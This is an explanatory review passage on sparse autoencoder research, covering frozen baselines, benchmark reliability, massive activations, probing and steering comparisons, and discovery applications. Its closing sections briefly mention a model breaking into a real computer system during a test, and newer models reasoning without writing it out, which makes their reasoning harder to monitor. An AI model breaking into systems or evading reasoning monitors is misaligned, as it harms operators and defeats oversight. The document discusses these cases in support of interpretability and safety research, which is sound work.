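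- *Soft-frozen decoder*: The directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- *Frozen encoder*: The weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, and the autoencoder learns the thresholds and directions.

The paper's headline figures compare the best baseline with the trained autoencoder on each measure: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Probing uses labelled examples to choose the single latent that best predicts a concept, and editing measures how precisely the latents can be used to change a fact. But no single baseline did this well on everything, as these results for BatchTopK show:

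| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An autoencoder with a frozen decoder may have latents that respond to meaningful properties, because its encoder is trained. Probing depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so the near-tie between frozen and trained decoders shows that probing doesn't test the latents' directions. Automated labelling doesn't test them either, for the same reason.

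The frozen encoder is a better test of random responses, and it did noticeably worse. Guessing would score 0.5 on probing, so the frozen encoder achieved about 62% of the trained autoencoder's improvement over chance. Only about 30% of its latents had a labelling score above 0.7. Still, 0.64 is high for random responses, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by luck. Their labelling test also had the familiar weakness of using random text as the alternative.

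The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model, the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.09 to a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a true feature is extremely unlikely to lie within the permitted range of any starting point, but even a small overlap with a feature can be useful, as it was in the latent for "short" that had absorbed initial S.

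Under a stricter limit, which required each latent to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting point, the probing score was 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. This is stronger evidence that the scores depend on something other than correct directions, although each latent could still have a similarity of about 0.31 to a true feature.

### Does a causal effect settle the question?

The editing test seems to provide the missing causal evidence. It replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as its language. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

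At a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and in Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoders and all the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.53. We can learn little from these ties, because none of the edits was clearly better than doing nothing. The comparison is more informative at layer 12, where the frozen decoder achieved only about a quarter of the trained autoencoder's improvement over 0.5, so random directions did much worse than learned ones.

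The test also uses examples to learn which latents to swap, so it can find a useful combination even if none of the latents in it is meaningful on its own. A high score is therefore limited evidence about any one latent.

Across the models and layers tested, trained autoencoders did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Because there were only three training runs of each kind, the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the two perform equally well. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than of sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new autoencoder train all three baselines alongside it, use several random seeds and report the gap on each measure.

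### How reliable are the benchmarks?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. A good measure should give the same dictionary the same score each time, and the score should improve as the autoencoder trains and be higher when the dictionary contains more of the true features. Two of SAEBench's measures fell badly short of these criteria.

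Targeted probe perturbation trains a probe for each of several related concepts, such as professions, and removes the latents that matter most to one probe. The score is high if that probe performs much worse and the others don't. With 50 latents removed, the average score was 0.094, but differences between scores were unreliable below 0.083. With 500 removed, the score fell as the dictionary was trained, which would imply that an untrained dictionary was better.

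Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one trained on data where all the doctors are men, and removes latents to correct the bias. Chanin tested this measure on artificial data from SynthSAEBench, using a perfect dictionary that contained the true directions and activations. At the standard setting, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. He recommends abandoning both measures.

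Probing performed best, especially a version with 113 datasets instead of 5. On the artificial data, probing scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with the recovery of true features, counting only features that the dictionary was large enough to include. But in the easiest version, which uses 16 latents to predict a single feature, almost every trained dictionary scored above 99% while average recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test could not distinguish fairly good dictionaries from better ones.

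Automated labelling gave repeatable scores, but they could still be measuring the wrong thing. Chanin could not check them against known features because the artificial data contain no text. Researchers usually want to compare variants of one design, which is harder than comparing very different autoencoders. When Chanin trained four similar variants with three seeds each, only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

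### Comparing latents with concepts that people labelled

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs that people had labelled with attributes such as the pattern on a bird's breast. For each label, they chose up to three latents that together were active on the pictures with that label, to allow for one concept being split across several latents.

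They then edited pictures with an image generator so that only one property changed, for instance from a solid breast to a spotted one. The score is

(change in the latents for the added property) − (change in the latents for the removed property),

where each set of latents counts as 1 if any of them is active and 0 if none is. If "spotted" switches on and "solid" switches off, the score is 1 − (−1) = 2. If neither responds, it is 0.

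Some older measures hardly changed for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, and one was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for trained ones. But the average score fell almost to zero in both cases, and the match with the labels also fell clearly, so it is possible to design tests that trained dictionaries pass and random ones fail. However, an untrained autoencoder is easier to distinguish from a trained one than the partly trained baselines of Korznikov and colleagues are, so it would be useful to test against those baselines next.

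Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits, probably because having more latents produces more accidental matches. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend moderate sizes. Their method depends on the quality of the labels and can only assess latents for concepts that people have labelled. A good result would make a dictionary's other latents more credible, but it would not test them directly.

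### The most active latents

An average over all latents can hide a problem with the ones that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, ranked latents by dominance, the share of a dictionary's total activation that a latent contributes on an average input. A few latents usually contribute far more than their number would suggest. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the activation on each input.

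A language model received a latent's description and three passages, on which the latent was weakly, moderately and strongly active, and had to order the passages by how active the latent was. Guessing would be right one time in six. Across more than 600 autoencoders, the model was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was largest for BatchTopK and TopK autoencoders. It wasn't significant for JumpReLU autoencoders or for Gated ones, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

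Zhang and Wang interpret this as hidden polysemanticity. The gap remained when they compared latents that were active equally often, so frequency alone doesn't explain it. But the gap is only 2.3 percentage points, and a latent with a single meaning could also score badly because its strength is hard to describe.

Dominant latents were also more likely to duplicate one another. In the median dictionary, the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per latent as the average. For example, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "my" and "whose". Both were active on only 7 of 366 tokens, but their directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model had very similar effects on its output. Someone who traced that output to one of the latents could easily mistake the context in which the latent is active for its effect. Zhang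 and Wang recommend checking dominant latents separately before using a dictionary to explain or change a model.

### Massive activations

Language models produce a few very large values at particular coordinates and tokens, which researchers call massive activations. Early layers produce these values, which attract attention to those tokens. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations can concentrate up to 99.9% of an activation's variance in a single direction, the first principal component.

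This makes explained variance misleading. If a share w of the variance lies along the main direction, the unexplained share is

w × (unexplained share along that direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share of the rest).

If 99% of the variance lies along one main direction, a dictionary that copies that direction perfectly but loses half of the remaining variance still explains 99.5% of the total. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

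Massive activations also distort measures of importance. A TopK autoencoder can reconstruct the activation (8, 0) with one latent pointing along (1, 0), or with two latents pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with the value 5, whose second components cancel. Another run might use (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) instead. Removing the first latent of the (0.8, ±0.6) pair leaves (4, −3), which has a second component that the original activation lacked. The resulting damage to the model makes the latent look important, although it has no meaning of its own.

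As this account predicts, the most important latents were often the least stable. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. The two Gemma 2 models, where the main direction was less dominant, didn't have this problem. In another test on four models, removing only the part of a latent outside the main direction caused 88–100% of the damage of removing the whole latent, which fits the idea that the damage comes from broken cancellation.

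An L1 penalty is one fix. In the example, the penalty is 8 for the single latent and 10 for the pair, so it favours the single one. Adding it to TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Delisle and Tan prefer to remove the main direction before training and add it back to the finished copy. In the affected models, this raised the share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% and also improved the copies of everything else. For an existing dictionary, the ranking can exclude latents that partly align with the main direction.

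The new rankings were also more useful for changing the models' behaviour. The researchers selected five latents from the top 50 and used them to switch a model between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. With the original rankings, this never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the misleading latents, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time.

These repairs mainly change which latents rank highest. Across whole dictionaries, only 44–68% of latents recurred in another run even after the main direction was dealt with, so massive activations can't be the only reason different runs find different latents.

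## What has the search found that nobody had specified?

If the latents of a sparse autoencoder correspond to properties that a network represents, they should be useful for some practical tasks. Such tasks are a demanding test because they have right answers and older methods to compare against. In 2025, two large comparisons tested autoencoders on tasks like these, and simpler methods performed better in both.

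### Classifying text with latents

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the activation at the last token. They then compared ordinary probes trained on this activation with probes trained on only the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents whose average values differed most between the two classes.

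An activation consists of thousands of numbers, so with 20 labelled examples many directions will separate the two classes by luck. A probe that can use only a few meaningful latents has fewer such directions to choose from, which was a good reason to expect the latents to help. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also tested training sets with as few as two examples, sets in which one class outnumbered the other by 19 to 1, and sets with up to half the labels flipped.

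Most of these tests simulate a researcher who already has five ordinary methods and adds the autoencoder probes. The researcher picks whichever method does best on validation data, then uses it on test data. Adding a method can therefore lower the test score. Suppose an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.87 on test data, while the best ordinary method scores 0.90 and 0.89. The researcher will pick the autoencoder probe and lose 0.02 on the test data.

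With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding autoencoder probes didn't improve average performance. With flipped labels, where validation data can't be trusted, logistic regression also did better than the autoencoder probes in a direct comparison.

Autoencoder probes also often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.64 on French sentences because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase. An auditor who assumed that the latent represented the concept of a living room would have missed every mention of it in French.

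Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that classifiers built on latents slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the baseline was too weak. The earlier latent classifiers used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, and the baseline used the highest value of each activation coordinate, a method that works poorly for coordinates. On 60 tasks, probes that used latents from the whole text beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, by learning which tokens to attend to.

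### Steering towards 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model wrote the training examples, 144 per concept. To test steering, the researchers had the steered model follow ordinary instructions, and a second language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

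3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1, and counts as 0 if any rating is 0. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every line but writes gibberish therefore scores nothing.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, the difference between class averages, the simplest labelled probe, was among the best methods. Autoencoders weren't competitive at either task.

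The list of concepts came from automated labels of the autoencoders' own latents. If a label was wrong, the latent was used to steer towards a concept it didn't represent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels based on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for latents that were active on posts with the tag and inactive on the rest. They discarded latents with little influence on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

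Steering with these latents came close to the benchmark's figure for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, although prompting still worked better. Bad names were probably part of the problem in AxBench. But keeping only the 50 best matches also made the task easier than steering towards concepts from a long list. And because the names now came from people's tags, the steering succeeded on concepts that somebody had already specified.

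Prompting's win matters to anyone who wants to steer a model toward a topic such as baseball. It is weak evidence about whether a latent is a real feature, because companies train chat models to follow prompts. The labelled probe is a more serious competitor to the autoencoder because both use the same activations.

### Known and unknown concepts

After seeing these results and its own, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority. Peng and colleagues replied that the comparisons tested the wrong skill, because they supplied the concepts that a discovery method has to find.

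They also explain why autoencoders should do worse when the concept is known. An autoencoder's copy of an activation leaves out some information, so a probe on the latents has less information to use than a probe on the original activation. This can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out irrelevant information should help when examples are scarce, and it didn't.

Unreliable latents also do less harm in discovery, according to Peng and colleagues. Suppose a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract clicks, but it misses a third of those headlines. The researcher can test the idea by having people or a language model mark every headline about protests, then counting the clicks. The test doesn't use the latent, so the latent's errors don't affect the result. A classifier built on the same latent would make those errors every time it was used.

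This is right about concepts that the search proposes, but it doesn't help with those the search misses, such as most of the rare features in the tests on artificial data, because there is nothing to check.

Kantamneni and colleagues made two small discoveries that test the reply. In one dataset, the task was to tell texts by people from texts by ChatGPT. A latent scored 0.82 although it was active mainly on punctuation. The researchers checked how the texts ended and found that ChatGPT's more often ended with a full stop and people's with a space. Nobody had specified this flaw in the dataset, so it was a discovery in the sense that Peng and colleagues mean. But an ordinary probe could have revealed it too. When the researchers ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation.

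The other dataset contained sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the result differed from the label for 25% of them. Logistic regression picked out similar errors. The latent was right more often than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but all the methods were about equally accurate overall, so the latent was presumably right less often on the correctly labelled ones. It may simply have followed the given labels less closely.

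In both cases, however, the researchers first noticed the fault using latents, and tried the ordinary method afterwards, when they knew what to look for. A fairer test would give the latents to one team and the probe to another, and tell neither about the fault. Kantamneni and colleagues also see an advantage for autoencoders in principle, because a probe combines every cue into a single direction, while latents can show several cues separately.

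### The argument with DeepMind

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, questioned the conclusion drawn from the probing experiments in a public exchange with members of the DeepMind team. He argued that a probe on a few of an autoencoder's latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe, even if the autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts. The experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that could be false however good the autoencoder's dictionary is.

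A DeepMind researcher replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but a clear gap suggests that the dictionary lacks the right concept. The team's example was harmful intent in a user's request. If an ordinary probe can detect it but the latents can't, either the autoencoder is poor or the network doesn't have that concept.

The second possibility, suggested by one commenter, is that the network might use a property of its own that differs slightly from harmful intent as people define it. Suppose the two agree on 95% of requests. A latent that matched the network's property perfectly would then score 95% against human labels, while a probe trained on those labels could combine several properties and score higher. The latent would still be the better guide to what the network will do. One could test this by comparing how well the latent and the probe predict whether the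 model refuses a request.

The DeepMind researcher added that the decision wasn't based on probing alone. Several other practical uses had failed, and faults such as absorption and missing features kept turning up. The few successes either seemed contrived or were in discovery, where the researcher agreed most of the interesting applications lay. The two sides were therefore closer than the announcement suggests, and differed mainly over how much discovery is worth.

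Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody had anticipated. He attributed more to cases where people can name a distinction but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model might give the answer it represents as correct, or the answer it predicts people will believe is correct. The two answers are usually the same when people can check them.

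Such cases don't fit neatly into the division between known and unknown concepts, because the concept is known but nobody has the labels that would give labelled probes an advantage. All 113 tasks came with labels, so none was of this kind. Another participant doubted that the problem would come up much in practice if people put enough effort into creating suitable data.

### What predicts clicks

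The clearest successes for discovery concern text rather than networks. Movva and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which properties of a headline predict how many readers engage with it, and which properties of a speech in the US Congress predict the speaker's party. As Peng and colleagues describe it, the method has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the texts.
2. Select the latents that best predict the outcome.
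3. Have a language model describe each selected latent, which turns it into a hypothesis.

The method needs labels for the outcome, such as the number of clicks, but none for the concepts. The autoencoder for headlines had latents for protests, economic inequality and "how to" questions, among many others. The one for speeches had latents for tax cuts that benefit the wealthy and for criticism of Congress for doing nothing. Some were less promising, such as a latent for people named Katie or Kathryn.

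Searching so many candidates can produce false positives. If a dictionary has 5,000 latents and none of them is related to clicks, about 250 will still pass a significance test at the 5% level. The hypotheses therefore need to be tested on texts that weren't used to choose them. Those that pass are still only correlations. Headlines about protests, for example, might get more clicks because they appear on days with dramatic news.

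Movva and colleagues compared the method with simpler ones, including asking a language model for hypotheses, sorting the texts by topic and counting short phrases. The autoencoder produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. It also did better than selecting coordinates of the embeddings directly, so the sparse dictionary itself improved the results.

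This is the best evidence for the claim that autoencoders are good at discovery. Movva also co-wrote the position paper that makes the claim, so an independent replication would be valuable. The comparison should also be repeated with current language models, which can read far more text at once and notice subtler patterns than those of early 2025.

Success here is little evidence that the latents are real features of a network. The researchers check their hypotheses about headlines on headlines, so a hypothesis can be true even if the embedding model doesn't use the latent it came from. A dictionary with random parts might also produce some good hypotheses. The frozen baselines would be easy to add to this comparison.

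### What models do differently

Researchers can apply the same method to text that models write. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) looked for latents that distinguish the answers of two versions of a model. They found that OLMo 2 13B was better than the 7B version at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", a difference few people would have thought to test for. In December 2025, Jiang and colleagues published a set of tools for comparing datasets in this way.

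Movva and colleagues also applied it to the human preference data that companies use to train chatbots, in which people choose the better of two answers. Some of the latents that predicted these choices reflected unwelcome preferences. People chose toxic answers unusually often and tended to reject answers that stressed environmental sustainability. A company could use these findings to clean its data before a model learns the same preferences.

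The obvious alternative is to have a language model read a sample of both sets of answers and list the differences. Peng and colleagues don't say how the autoencoders would compare with this method in these two cases. Sampling can miss rare differences. If a habit appears in one answer out of 1,000, a sample of 200 will contain no example of it about 82% of the time. Latents can be counted over the whole dataset with little computation, so a difference between 1 in 1,000 and 3 in 1,000 would show up in a large enough collection. But this works only if the autoencoder has a latent for the habit, and it may not have one for a rare habit.

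Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a language model adding 36 and 59 uses one unit for adding numbers near 40 and 50 and another for results that end in 5. Together these give 95. A model that carried the one, as children learn to, would give the same answer, so researchers couldn't tell the two methods apart from answers alone. The discovery is about the network itself, and researchers can test it by changing the units.

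### Fish, butterflies and proteins

Scientists would like to use networks trained on images or proteins to find things in nature that nobody has noticed. Methods for this are hard to test because there is no answer key for unknown facts. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether its method could find known facts without being told about them.

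They trained autoencoders on the activations of the image model DINOv3 and compared them with older methods on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. For each type of object, they took the latent, component or cluster that best predicted where it appeared:

| Method | Average precision | Types of object found |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (k-means) | 0.03 | 3% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.09 | 8% |
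| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.09 | 8% |
| Sparse autoencoder (ReLU) | 0.22 | 26% |
| Sparse autoencoder (Matryoshka with TopK) | 0.39 | 58% |

A type counts as found if its precision is at least 0.3. The autoencoders had 16,384 latents and principal component analysis only 256 components, so the autoencoders had many more chances of a lucky match. That doesn't fully explain the result, because k-means had 16,384 clusters and came last. K-means did win on one measure. The 16 image patches that best fitted a cluster were slightly more likely to show the same kind of object than the top 16 for a latent in either type of autoencoder, though the Matryoshka version was within a percentage point.

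On photographs of fish, the same method found seven of ten body parts that biologists had marked. Parts that covered few patches were much harder to find.

The third test is closest to real research. *Heliconius* butterflies of different species have evolved to look almost identical, and it took biologists decades to find the small differences in their wings. Beattie and colleagues trained autoencoders on 24,800 photographs and ranked the latents by how well they separate two lookalikes:

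selectivity = 2 × |U/(n₁n₂) − ½|.

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of photographs of each kind. U is the number of pairs, one photograph of each kind, in which the photograph of the first kind activates the latent more strongly. With 100 photographs of each kind, there are 10,000 pairs, and the selectivity is 0.8 if U is 9,000 and 0 if U is 5,000.

A co-author who is an expert on the butterflies examined the top five latents for each of three pairs of lookalikes. For each pair, three to five of these latents matched known distinguishing traits, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch, and the first-ranked latent always did. One photograph that ranked highly for the wrong species turned out to be mislabeled.

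The expert's judgments would have been more reliable if the high-ranked and low-ranked latents had been shown in random order, without the expert knowing which was which. The older methods were also tested only on everyday photographs, so it isn't clear that finding butterfly traits requires an autoencoder. A current vision-language model, given photographs of both species, might list the same traits. Beattie and colleagues say that they rediscovered known traits and haven't yet found new ones. The latents that matched no known trait are the interesting ones for a biologist, but they could equally reflect the lighting or how the specimens were pinned.

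Peng and colleagues cite Adams and colleagues (2025), who found that some latents in protein models predict whether a protein stays stable when heated. These latents suggest hypotheses about how a protein's structure determines its properties, which laboratory experiments could test.

### Teaching chess grandmasters

The most ambitious attempt to learn a concept from a network concerns chess, and it didn't use an autoencoder. Schut and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself. AlphaZero considers many lines of play before it moves, so its own search can supply the contrast that a labelled probe gets from people. The researchers looked for a vector v with few nonzero entries such that

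v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻,

where z⁺ is an activation from the line AlphaZero preferred and z⁻ one from a worse line.

Most such vectors are of no interest, so the search kept only those that were teachable and new. A vector was teachable if a weaker version of the network could learn to choose the same moves as AlphaZero by training on positions that illustrated the vector. It was new if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.

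Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on the surviving vectors, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions based on the same vectors. All four did better on the new positions. They learned the unnamed concepts from examples alone, so this approach avoids the main limit of automated labelling.

The improvement is only suggestive, because it comes from four players and a small number of positions. The players may have improved by getting used to AlphaZero's general style. A useful comparison would be a second group that studied AlphaZero's most surprising moves, selected without the vectors, since strong players might learn just as much from those.

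### How laboratories use these tools now

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team went beyond lowering the priority of autoencoders and announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a shift from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on safety problems for which interpretability has an advantage. Neel Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team would now measure progress on tasks that researchers can test on today's models and that stand in for important safety problems, instead of by the quality of a dictionary.

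Anthropic described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalise. Its priorities include detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

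In an investigation of this kind, researchers know the question but not the answer. For example, after a model has broken into a real computer system during a test, they want to know how it interpreted the situation and what influenced its decision. They can't train a probe for every possible answer. Peng and colleagues expect unlabelled methods to do best in this situation, and Anthropic used natural language autoencoders this way before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. When the property is already known and labelled examples exist, ordinary classifiers are usually still better, as Shone and Dunlap also found for neurons.

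The alternative to all these methods that takes the least effort is to read what a model writes, including its reasoning. Lindsey gives the declining usefulness of this approach as a reason for the new priorities. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A method that only matches a careful reader today could therefore become more valuable without improving. But its findings would also become harder to check, because investigators check them partly against the written reasoning.
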